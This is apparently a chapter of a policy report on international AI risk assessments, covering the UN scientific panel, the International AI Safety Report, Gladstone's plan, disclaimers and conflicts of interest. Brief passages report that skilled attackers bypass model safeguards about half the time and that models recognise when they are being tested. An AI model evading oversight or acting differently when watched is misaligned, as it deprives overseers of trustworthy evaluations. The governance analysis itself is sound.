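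On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control and called for states to explore an international institution to set standards and verify compliance. The brief can hardly have prompted the declaration, since diplomats must have been negotiating it for weeks. Bengio also addressed the Security Council in September. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, all the other speakers except the member countries' representatives came from the industry. The article suggests that Ressa would have been a good addition, since no women spoke. In November, Guterres asked governments to agree by 2027 on a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in May 2027, before the second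 Global Dialogue in New York.

### The search for a permanent home

In 2025, the UK agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report only until they found it a suitable long-term international home. They had not found one by the next edition, and the UK again commissioned the report and supported it from its own institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

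In August 2024, after a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment held with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Pouget and colleagues concluded that one organisation could not do everything governments wanted. Including every country makes the work slower and the subject broader, and involving officials in the drafting wins their support but invites political bargaining over the findings. They cited accusations that the IPCC made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. They therefore proposed that scientists and governments write a broad report together at the UN over several years, much as the IPCC does. Outside the UN, independent scientists would write a yearly report only on advanced AI, with little input from officials.

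The yearly report would still need a host. They compared three candidates on competence, independence from governments and companies, robustness against political and commercial disputes, and global inclusiveness:

| Candidate host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
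| International Science Council, which coordinates scientific bodies | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The safety institutes' rating for robustness has held up worst. Pouget and colleagues thought that a small, friendly and technical group was unlikely to have dramatic disagreements. Two years later, the White House reportedly asked American companies to make the British institute wait for new models. The OECD has a related difficulty because it normally needs the consensus of all 38 members, including the United States. The International Science Council looks better than it did in 2024 because American reluctance can't block its work, nor can any other single government. But it usually raises money project by project, and Pouget and colleagues doubted that it could deal with AI companies from a position of strength.

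They did not recommend that the UN host the expert report, because its staff lacked the British institute's technical knowledge and a single organisation would struggle to keep the two processes apart. But if only one report were possible, they thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most viable choice.

The UN General Assembly created a panel of scientists who report every year and gave governments no power to approve the text, which was close to the reverse of what governments had proposed. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide the panel and a larger role in nominating its members, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Richer countries prevailed on guidance, and developing countries secured requirements for geographical balance and "due consideration" for governments' nominees.

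In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* suggested a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report, add footnotes of dissent and change the wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. This would have avoided a weakness of the IPCC's procedure, which lets any one government block a sentence. But a two-thirds majority could have weakened a finding that the scientists thought sound, and the scientists would then have had to add the footnotes themselves.

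As a result, there are now two international reports by scientists, both with Bengio in a leading role, but no process in which governments negotiate a shared text about the evidence. The closest is the Global Dialogue, whose co-chairs must hold talks in 2027 on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, rather than on what the science shows.

### Speed and depth against breadth

Bengio's team published its report six months after the Bletchley Park summit, while the UN took more than 21 months to go from the Global Digital Compact to a preliminary report. But diplomacy and the selection of members took up most of that time, and the panel finished within four months of meeting. Leaving governments out of the drafting probably saved the panel a great deal of time, since the Council on Foreign Relations puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years.

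The difference in depth is larger. The preliminary report is 59 pages long, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, which is about eight pages for each of its seven areas if they are covered evenly. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues has about 150 pages before the references, including eight on loss of control alone. An official who must decide whether a company's safeguards against biological misuse are adequate will get much more from the longer report, but it has little on how AI may affect schools or farming, since the team left most such questions to others.

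The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, not many more than the 29 that nominated people for the 2026 safety report. The UN panel's main advantage is that every country had a say in creating it, including the many that Britain did not invite to Bletchley Park. Its members also write the UN report themselves, while most of the safety report's nominees only comment. A country has more reason to take a report seriously if its citizens helped write it, although the panel's members do not represent their governments.

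The two reports have also begun to overlap. Bengio's team narrowed its scope to leave the broader questions to the UN, but the UN panel then featured frontier AI and catastrophic risk prominently and devoted its first brief to loss of control. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel covered the everyday harms of existing systems in less depth. If the panel continues this way, governments will have two accounts of the same risks and still lack a thorough account of the others. Pouget and colleagues wanted the two processes to cooperate while each focused on what it did best.

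The UN panel's future is also less secure than its size suggests. Its members' terms run until February 2029, but in the session that opens in September 2027 the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel. By then the panel may have published only one comprehensive report. Bengio's report has a simpler arrangement but is no more secure, because it depends on a British minister's willingness to keep paying for the secretariat.

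Neither design has secured American participation. The United States left the safety report's advisory panel, where it could have recorded a dissent in a footnote, and voted against the UN panel, whose text no government can change. More control over the wording might have kept it on the advisory panel, but its objection to the UN panel went beyond wording. It told the General Assembly that the UN should not be dealing with the subject at all. China is building up its own proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

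## What mandates and disclaimers do to a report

Governments that commission a study of AI risk rarely adopt it as their own position, and they usually say so in advance. The mandate limits the assessors before they start, and the disclaimer, usually on the opening pages, limits what readers may attribute to the sponsor. Sponsors can also repeat the disclaimer later. Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that in March 2024 a State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned Gladstone's plan, but stressed that it did not represent the views of the US government.

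The table compares five commissioned studies with an October 2023 discussion paper that Britain's science and technology department produced for the Bletchley Park summit. The discussion paper shows how a government disclaims its own work.

| Study | Who set the question | Policy advice | Disclaimer | How the sponsor spoke of it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI's plan, 2024 | A State Department bureau, in a public notice | The notice did not ask for new laws, but Gladstone proposed several | The authors' views "do not reflect the views" of the department or the government | An official repeated the disclaimer to CNN |
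| International Security Advisory Board, 2023 | Bonnie Jenkins, an under secretary of state | Yes, giving it is the board's job | The views are not official positions of the department | The department released the report |
| California working group, 2025 | Governor Newsom | Principles that officials "could consider"; the group took no side on bills | Scholarly work by people acting in their own capacity | Newsom's office presented it as a response to President Trump |
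| International AI Safety Report, since 2024 | Governments at Bletchley Park | No | The advisory panel gave "technical feedback only"; the report endorses no policy | Britain called the interim report "a landmark moment of international collaboration" |
| UN panel's preliminary report, 2026 | The UN General Assembly | "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" | It "does not represent the views of the United Nations" | Guterres told governments "do not wait" |
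| British discussion paper, 2023 | The British government | Its purpose was to inform the summit | It "does not represent government policy" | A minister referred to "our assessment" of the risks |

The State Department disclaimed all of Gladstone's views, while the British government said only that its paper was not policy, which left ministers free to endorse its account of the risks.

### How a mandate limits advice

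The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies, even when its subject invites them. In November 2025, the UK government published an update to the report, covering how companies and governments manage AI risk. The update found that skilled attackers who get ten attempts can still bypass a model's safeguards about half the time, and that at least twelve companies had published frameworks for managing frontier risks, more than double the number a year earlier. It does not address whether twelve is enough, or what a government should do about a model whose safeguards fail that often, whereas the Gladstone report would probably have proposed a rule.

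The Australian government, which had a nominee on the advisory panel, tells the public in its *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. This restraint helps keep governments with different policies on the same panel. Britain relies on voluntary testing and the EU has binding rules, but both can accept a count of companies' frameworks. Writers still influence policy when they choose which facts to stress. For example, the November update's opening highlights include the finding that open-weight models lag less than a year behind the best closed ones, and many readers will see that as a reason to restrict open-weight models.

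The UN panel has more latitude. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes existing forums for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists as partial and ad hoc. It adds that "more sustained processes are needed" and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for hosting them. This is very close to a recommendation, and it favours the organisation that created the panel.

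Guterres was free to go further than the panel. In the United Nations transcript of the launch, he drew "a single lesson" from the findings, that governments and their citizens will lose influence over the outcome if AI keeps advancing and countries have no common rules. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "We can no longer say we did not know." When scientists may not recommend policy, their sponsor can present its own preference as the lesson of their work. Guterres's advice is close to the panel's warnings, but another politician could accept every finding and conclude that poorer countries need computing power more urgently than rules.

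Mandates also limit the subjects a report can cover. The UN panel concluded that its mandate's exclusion of military matters also covers malicious uses of chemical and biological technology, as far as they concern the military. It listed misuse by groups outside government among the questions on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. The science of military and non-military misuse overlaps, because an army laboratory and a terrorist could ask a model the same question.

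### Labels and notes on British documents

GOV.UK, the British government's website, puts a label above the title of each publication, but the label does not always show whose views the publication contains. The site's guidance for its editors, *Publications*, defines an "independent report" as one that the government commissioned and a non-government organisation wrote, and a "policy paper" as one that explains the government's position. "Research and analysis", however, can be work by the government, for the government or independent of it. *Inside Government content formats* (2013) defined that label the same way.

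By these definitions, the "independent report" label on Hogarth's progress reports is wrong, because the Frontier AI Taskforce was a government team. The label would suit the interim edition of Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* much better, since the UK government commissioned it and outsiders wrote it, but that is labelled "research and analysis". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a summary of the roundtable talks at Bletchley Park, has the oddest label. It is classed as a "policy paper", but according to its introduction, Britain is publishing it as chair of the summit, "not as a UK government policy document".

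The "independent report" label on Hogarth's reports is probably a routine choice, since an editor picks it from a drop-down menu. *Document type*, a technical page about the site, counts 4,451 pages with that label, including advice from the UK's chief medical officers, who work for government. The label is therefore weak evidence that anybody wanted to exaggerate Hogarth's independence.

Labels can matter after an election because GOV.UK marks some documents as the work of a previous government, and its guidance warns that the wrong label can trigger this by mistake. The UK government's statement announcing the international report now has a notice linking it to Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. The discussion paper has no such notice. Officials easily added another annex to it in April 2025, under a Labour government, because the paper had never been Conservative policy.

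The notes inside the discussion papers are more informative than the labels. The note on policy status is on the summary page of the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023). The paper itself adds that it does not represent the views of its eight expert reviewers, who "only provided comments for consideration". The annex on future risks by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has a similar note, as does the 2025 annex, the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* also warns that it was produced quickly and may have missed some evidence. That warning helps a reader judge the content more than the note on policy status does, which only helps them judge how the government might use it.

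The exception is the security annex, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, which draws partly on intelligence assessments. Its web version has no note on policy status. It uses a fixed probability scale, on which "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. The note may be missing because such judgements are worth little if nobody takes responsibility for them, or the omission may have been an oversight.

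### What the disclaimers are for

Some disclaimers mainly protect the people who worked on a study. Yoshua Bengio worries much more about catastrophic AI risk than Arvind Narayanan does, but both could review the British discussion paper because neither had to endorse it. The UN panel's forty members serve "in their personal capacities", and no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Without that disclaimer, they would have had to agree on every line or drop whatever any of them disliked. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous".

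Bengio and colleagues describe the contributors to the 2026 International AI Safety Report as independent experts who collectively had full discretion over its content. But the report's November 2025 update carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any of the supporting governments, so a reader who doubts a particular claim can't tell whether anybody personally believes it. The disclaimer makes sense for the writers, who each had to accept other people's sentences, but less sense for the chair, who has the final say on wording and takes "ultimate responsibility" for the result.

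Disclaimers also let ministers publish advice without committing to it. In October 2023, the British government published a list of safety processes that AI companies might adopt. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* said that these processes did not represent "government policy that must be enacted". Sponsors can disclaim the opinions in a study while still owning the text. The Crown owns the November 2025 update, which has a departmental research number, and the UN holds the copyright in its panel's report.

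Much of the wording is routine. The longest paragraph of the UN panel's disclaimer covers the legal status of territories, the mention of companies' products and the interpretation of treaties, and would suit a UN report on another subject equally well.

American agencies also use standard disclaimers, and some are compulsory. For research and development contracts, the Defense Department's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation includes clause 252.235-7010, which requires contractors to state in their publications that the opinions are their own and do not necessarily reflect the department's views. USAID, the foreign aid agency, used a similar clause.

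Gladstone's disclaimer resembles these. Harris and colleagues describe their plan on its cover as "produced for review by" the State Department, a phrase USAID's contractors also used. The cover cites no clause or award number, so it doesn't prove that the State Department required the wording. If the award was a cooperative agreement, as the bureau had advertised, any requirement would have come from its terms, not from procurement rules. The award document would show whether the department required the wording.

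The usual disclaimer is that a study does "not necessarily" reflect the sponsor's views, but Gladstone's cover omits "necessarily". The department can hardly have meant this literally, because it would be denying that it agreed with anything in the plan, even that AI might help people make biological weapons, a danger its own advisory board had just warned it about. The department had also yet to review the document the cover describes, so the disclaimer can't be its judgment of the contents.

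### Whether readers notice

Several journalists correctly presented Gladstone's plan as work the government had commissioned, not as the government's own warning. CNN's headline called it a "State Dept.-commissioned report", and the headlines in Time and over Krietzberg's article used "government-commissioned". Egan put the department's denial in his fourth paragraph, next to its confirmation that it had commissioned the work. He also quoted a White House spokesperson, who praised President Biden's executive order on AI but did not discuss Gladstone's proposals.

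The word "commissioned" is accurate, but it probably influences readers more than the disclaimer does. It helps explain why national news organisations covered a plan by a four-person company. It also appears in CNN's headline, while the disclaimer comes later. Someone who read only that the State Department had commissioned a report warning of an "extinction-level" threat might reasonably assume that the department agreed.

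British ministers made the disclaimer harder to notice. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* announced that the government "officially publishes" the report, and quoted Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, saying that Britain was the first country "to formally summarise the risks". The same day, Landi's *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?* (2023) reported in the Independent that Sunak had laid out "the Government's evaluation" of AI. In the foreword to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a minister later claimed that Britain had been the first to publish "our assessment" of the risks.

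None of this strictly contradicts the note on the paper, which stated that the paper was not policy but left open whether it was the government's assessment, so Landi's description was fair. But only an unusually attentive reader would see that ministers had endorsed the paper's facts without promising to act on them.

Experts can misread disclaimers as well. Tucker and colleagues, who criticised the UN panel for smoothing over disagreement, quoted its disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The panel had written that no member was *expected* to endorse every point, so all forty members might have agreed with everything.

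These examples show how journalists, ministers and academics described the studies. They can't show what the public understood, which would take an experiment.

### Candour or an excuse

Experts may write more frankly if nobody can mistake their words for policy. Gladstone's plan partly supports this. It proposed a ban on the largest training runs and conceded that some of its recommendations might be flawed, two kinds of statement that ministers rarely publish.

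The British papers allow a closer comparison, because one government published them for the same summit. The security annex, which has no disclaimer in its web version, judged that regulation around the world was incomplete and "highly likely" failing to anticipate future developments, and that governments would "highly likely" lack full insight into companies' progress. Officials evidently didn't need a disclaimer to publish candid findings about governments. However, the annex proposes no policies, and sponsors have more reason to fear recommendations than findings. A disclaimer probably does more for authors who want to propose something unpopular.

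The case against disclaimers is that a sponsor can disown a study it paid for without explaining what the study got wrong. The State Department came close to this. A department official told CNN that it commissioned Gladstone's plan because it constantly assesses how AI fits with its goal of protecting American interests. In Egan's account, the official did not say which findings the department accepted. Sponsors can also be inconsistent. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres looked to the panel for "an authoritative reference point", although the UN disclaims the panel's report. A sponsor can stress the experts' authority or point to the disclaimer, depending on whether it likes the conclusion.

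The complaint is fair, but removing the disclaimer would not solve the problem, because a department can ignore a study just as easily without one. Requiring the department to reply would help more. American law already requires a president to tell Congress what will follow from a presidential committee's public report. The State Department could have kept the disclaimer on the cover of Gladstone's plan and still published a list of the recommendations it accepted, with reasons for rejecting the others. But officials who had to answer every recommendation might write narrower mandates or forbid recommendations altogether.

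Drafts would be the best evidence of whether disclaimers let authors write more candidly. If they do, officials' comments should change reports with disclaimers less than comparable reports without them. Drafts from American advisory committees are in principle open to inspection, so a researcher could start with the International Security Advisory Board. Gladstone's drafts, and the comments on them, would be harder to get. Internal memos could show whether anybody at the State Department considered the recommendations one by one or treated the disclaimer as a reason not to.

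The effect on readers would be easier to test. A researcher could give three randomly assigned groups the same summary of Gladstone's plan. The first group would see no sponsor, the second would learn that the State Department had commissioned the plan, and the third would also see the disclaimer. The researcher would then ask everyone whether the American government agreed with the plan. If the second and third groups gave similar answers, the disclaimer would be failing to inform the public, even if it helped the authors write freely.

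## Whether the assessors were independent of companies, donors and sponsors

A disclaimer can show whose opinions a study contains, but not who else pays its authors, what shares they own or where they may work next. Journalists, MPs and academics have raised these questions about several government-commissioned studies of frontier AI.

Almost everything critics have found is evidence of a tie, such as a shareholding, a grant or a second job. Evidence that a tie changed a finding might be a draft that differs from the published text, with a record of who asked for the change, or a pattern in which authors with ties reach milder conclusions than similar authors without them. Some critics say they have no such evidence. A tie can still damage a study, because the people the study must persuade rarely see the drafts.

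### Ian Hogarth's investments

When Hogarth became chair of the British taskforce in June 2023, he was an investor in the industry it would assess. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* reported that he had invested in more than 40 start-ups through Plural, his venture capital firm. The obvious concern was that he could profit from his team's findings.

Ian Hogarth agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models (the large models behind products like ChatGPT) or safety tools for them, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Officials promised regular checks as the taskforce's work developed.

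That September a parliamentary committee asked for details. The top official at the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied, describing a full review and a joint statement that she and Hogarth had signed. The department would not publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive. She also said the taskforce came under the same conflict rules as the rest of the department. A UK government transparency record later listed Hogarth's company posts and the agreement's main requirements, the first of which limited his investments.

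The sale removed his most direct way to profit. His other interests are harder to judge. His declared posts included one at Oriole Networks, which develops optical links for AI data centres. Such a company benefits when developers train larger models, so it would stand to lose if British tests led to limits on training. The agreement may deal with that, but only people who have read it know. Commercial sensitivity is a fair reason to keep the details private before a sale, because a forced seller gets a worse price. It is a weaker reason afterwards, when the government could have named the companies whose shares he sold.

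Nobody has shown that his investments altered a test result, and the institute's first published findings on jailbreaks were unflattering to the developers.

### People who move between companies and government

The taskforce hired Jade Leung from OpenAI and others from DeepMind and Microsoft. It wanted them because they had worked at these companies, but that history could also make them less independent. A recruit may keep shares in the old employer, hope to return there, or trust former colleagues' explanation of a strange result. The department's ordinary conflict-of-interest rules covered them, as they did Hogarth.

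The most public dispute about such a move involved Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of Hogarth's advisory board, who later advised the prime minister on AI. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. In 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, and planned to remain ARIA's chair.

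Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister. She asked how officials had assessed it, how they would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict was too large to be handled by recusal (staying out of the decisions concerned).

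The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports an ARIA spokesperson's statement that the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards, under which Clifford would step back from any business where a conflict could arise. The arrangement lasted five days before he resigned. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* quotes him as saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction". He agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while ministers looked for a successor.

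Recusal would have been awkward in any case, because ARIA and Anthropic both help fund the Alignment Project, which the British testing institute runs, and Clifford would have had interests on two sides of the same partnership. None of this bears directly on the taskforce's findings, since Clifford advised it three years before he joined Anthropic. His critics objected to his holding two posts in 2026, not to anything he did in 2023. A company may hire a former adviser because he was helpful or because he knows how ministers think, and outsiders can't tell which from the appointment alone.

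### Suppliers and company money

Hogarth called the taskforce's eleven outside organisations partners, but at least one, the British AI company Faculty, had a contract. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) records that it was awarded on 4 October 2023. Some partners had also worked with AI developers, as ARC Evals had with OpenAI and Anthropic. ARC Evals was then part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano, a member of Hogarth's advisory board, had founded.

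A tester that needs invitations from companies has a reason not to embarrass them, but it also has experience that the taskforce could hardly find elsewhere. British procurement rules in 2023 required departments to prevent conflicts of interest, but they dealt mainly with officials who might favour a bidder, and much less with conflicts created by a bidder's other customers. The department could close that gap cheaply by publishing which AI developers each supplier works for.

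Companies also fund research organised by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the funders of the Alignment Project, alongside governments and foundations. The project supports outside researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that the project had £27 million from all its partners by February 2026 and was funding 60 projects. The institute tests models from some of the same companies. Their ability to withhold models already gives them more influence over the institute than the funding does, so the money probably adds little.

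Company staff sit on the UN panel. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. António Guterres said that all forty members would act as private individuals, independent of any government, company or institution, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. This describes how members ought to behave, but it can't make them independent of an employer who pays their salary.

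In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a stricter design, in which no one on the main committee would have had direct ties to industry or government. Companies would have given their views through a separate advisory council, and each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties. The General Assembly instead allowed at most two panel members from any one employer, so companies can't dominate the panel, but their staff can help write every chapter.

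In September 2026, a reporter asked Barral about recent warnings from former company researchers that AI could kill everyone. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her employer, Google, sells AI and so gains from a calmer public, but her remark is no evidence of its influence, because others at the same event made similar points. Maria Ressa, a journalist, complained that the debate was turning into ideology, and Yoshua Bengio wanted a rational discussion that was honest about uncertainty.

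The panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, published that day, is better evidence because it is a finding. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio's view that the incident raised "serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". That criticism applies to Google as well as OpenAI, so the company members did not keep it out. Only the drafts could show whether they softened it.

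### Donors in Washington and London

In 2023 the argument about donors mostly concerned people who advised officials, not people who wrote commissioned studies. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* mentions a 2023 Politico report on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists as fellows in government offices. Semafor describes Horizon as "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to Anthropic. The worry was that a donor preoccupied with catastrophic AI risk had put people into offices writing AI policy, and that the resulting rules might suit Anthropic.

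The critics had interests too. Semafor recounts how allies of faster AI development tried to interest journalists in links between Washington staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid much attention to AI risk. The funding was real, but the critics' motives help explain why it received more attention than, say, company lobbyists.

Staff whom American agencies borrow from non-profits are covered by the federal conflict-of-interest statute, which bars them from working on matters that affect their own or their employer's finances. The statute addresses only financial interests, so it does not disqualify a fellow who sincerely shares the donor's opinions and was chosen partly for that reason.

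Politico raised similar questions in London that September about the people around Rishi Sunak's AI policy. The taskforce's partners had some of the same backers, since Open Philanthropy had made grants to Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and RAND. These grants affect which tests exist more than the result of any one test. Whether a model breaks into a practice computer doesn't depend on who paid the tester. But foundations like Open Philanthropy had for years paid for much of the research on losing control of AI, so that field had organisations ready to help when Hogarth needed specialists quickly. A donor can shape a government's agenda this way without knowing that the government will ever seek help from the groups it funds.

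### The UN panel's funders

The UN panel lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation. A week after the panel published its preliminary report, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab argued that naming donors was not enough. The panel gave no amounts or conditions and did not separate money from help in kind, such as staff or meeting rooms. It also published no declarations of its members' interests.

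An opinion article criticised the UN panel for asking the public for trust without giving it the means to check, though it said this was "not evidence of capture". It also pointed out that the panel's report warns about the concentration of AI power while depending on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. The article disclosed Virginia Dignum's part in recommending the panel and the AI Policy Lab's grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation, but not the amounts. An opinion article needs less disclosure than a UN report, but the omission illustrates how common it is to name funders without amounts.

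Omidyar has a financial interest in at least one developer. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted in BizPac Review's *Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest allegations* (2026). BizPac Review is a partisan site, but the disclosure is the Guardian's own. The disclosure does not give the size of the holding or which part of the organisation owns it, so the body that funds the panel may not be the shareholder.

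The organisation also has policy preferences. Anamitra Deb, a managing director there, co-wrote *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*. The UN panel later called a UN-based platform for talks between developers and governments "one promising option". The two ideas are related, but many people Omidyar does not fund hold similar views.

Ahmed (2026) went further than the Umeå researchers, alleging in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The investigation appeared in Byline Times, a British newspaper, on 25 September. According to its headline, the companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

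Kahl reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interests before nominating them, and agreed remedies such as recusal where necessary. Officials who run such a procedure expect to find conflicts, so in acknowledging them they may only have been confirming that it had worked. Or they may have learned of some conflicts from a journalist, which would mean the procedure had failed. The UN could show which happened by publishing the declarations and a list of recusals.

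It is also unclear which way a donor's shares in Anthropic would sway the panel. Alarm about AI agents might lead to rules that cost Anthropic money, or it might help the company because it markets itself on safety. The panel's brief on OpenAI's agents embarrassed a competitor of Anthropic, but it also questioned training methods that the whole industry uses. To show that a donor had influenced the text, a critic would need evidence of a condition attached to the grant, a donor's comment on a draft or a topic that was dropped.

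Tucker and colleagues compared the panel with other scientific bodies, which vary considerably. The table adds what is known about the UN panel's procedure and the two British cases.

| Body or person | How it handles interests | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Individual declaration forms | A searchable database of the forms |
| World Health Organization | Members disclose before meetings and reports | The disclosed interests |
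| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | A standing committee reviews individual forms | Not the forms, which are confidential |
| UN panel on AI | Officials assess declarations before nomination | Funders' names, without amounts |
| Ian Hogarth | A signed agreement with the department | His company posts and the agreement's main requirements |
| Mila's contract for the International AI Safety Report | The department prepares a conflicts assessment | Confirmation that it did so |

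The Umeå researchers prefer the open end of this range, with a standing committee to enforce recusal. They also want contributions pooled so that no donor pays for a particular output. Pooling is more useful than publishing a list of donations, which would still leave readers guessing what each donor got. Some good candidates will refuse to list their finances if every member's declaration is published, though the European Medicines Agency appears to find experts anyway.

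### Mark Beall's political committee

When Gladstone AI published its plan in March 2024, Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the State Department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". He said Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no links to organisations with a vested interest in the outcome.

On the same day, Mark Beall launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC. This is an American political committee that may raise unlimited sums to influence elections as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Beall had written the plan with two others and was still Gladstone's chief executive in January. His co-founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was a Republican consultant, and Beall stressed that the group would work with both parties. He had initial funding and planned to raise millions of dollars for a campaign to educate voters about AI.

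Harris replied that the committee was entirely separate from Gladstone and that the firm had no part in choosing the date. Beall drew a closer connection when he praised the plan, which had proposed several laws, as a great service, said that "now, the real work begins", and called on Congress to pass a first law.

The committee already had money when it opened, two weeks after Gladstone delivered the plan, so Beall was probably arranging it while Gladstone was finishing the plan. American rules don't clearly cover this. The Federal Acquisition Regulation told agencies to watch for other work that could impair a contractor's objectivity, and the grant rules that may have governed the award require recipients to report possible conflicts, but neither was aimed at an author's next campaign. Election law is more useful to an outsider because it requires a super PAC to disclose its donors, which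 lets anyone check whether AI companies or foundations later funded the committee.

The committee is poor evidence that the plan's conclusions were bought. Its authors held their convictions about AI before the award, and those convictions most likely led to both the plan and the committee. When the plan came out, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed to a comment in which Edouard Harris had called the "paperclip maximizer" a deep and interesting question. The term refers to a thought experiment about an AI that destroys everything in order to make paperclips. The comment suggests the views he started with, but it does not amount to a conflict of interest.

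Harris's claim to neutrality is believable about money but doubtful about opinions. The State Department hired people who had already spent a year warning it about AI risk, and their report repeated the warning at greater length. At $250,000 a report, the bureau could also have paid a sceptical firm to answer the same question. Officials would have learned more from comparing the two reports than from either author's assurances.

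### When the sponsor runs the office

The testing institute houses the British half of the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also intended to pay Mila, Bengio's institute, £720,000 to recruit and pay the writers and production staff for the 2026 edition, according to the department's *International Resource* (2025). It held no competition for the contract because, it said, the writers had to answer to Bengio as chair and no other organisation could arrange this.

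The reasoning is sound, since writers on a civil service payroll would have been easier to pressure. But the arrangement that protects the writers from the department also makes the chair's own institute depend on the department for money. A minister also appointed Bengio directly and extended his term by twelve months, so the government could have replaced a chair who annoyed it before the next edition.

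The published text warns about models that recognise when they are being tested, which undermines confidence in the host institute's own work, so the chair does not seem to have been nervous about criticising it. The choice of subjects is more ambiguous. The 2026 edition dropped bias a year after ministers had told the institute to do the same. Bengio's team had a good reason, since the UN panel has a broader remit, but any influence from a sponsor would most likely have been on this choice. The secretariat's advice to Bengio on the scope would show whether there was any.

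Tucker and colleagues consider line-by-line approval of the summary the most serious independence problem of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It gives politicians far more power than a host government has over Bengio's report. But the politicians don't rewrite the scientific chapters, so readers can compare the approved summary with the chapters to see what is missing. Readers can't check a secretariat's suggestion to a chair this way unless somebody publishes it.

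The UN panel lies between the two. Governments can't vote on its text, but its secretariat sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policies to promote. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the panel's enthusiasm for spreading AI to poorer countries continues a position the UN has taken since 2019, and that its claims to independence need more support. The panel's view does match the UN's, but the General Assembly had asked it to cover opportunities as well as risks, so it could have reached that view by following its mandate. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the opposing point that governments won't use assessments unless they take account of political realities.

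### One expert with many appointments

Governments that want independent advice on frontier AI keep asking the same people. Yoshua Bengio sat on Hogarth's advisory board and reviewed both the British discussion paper and California's draft. Kahl lists his other positions:

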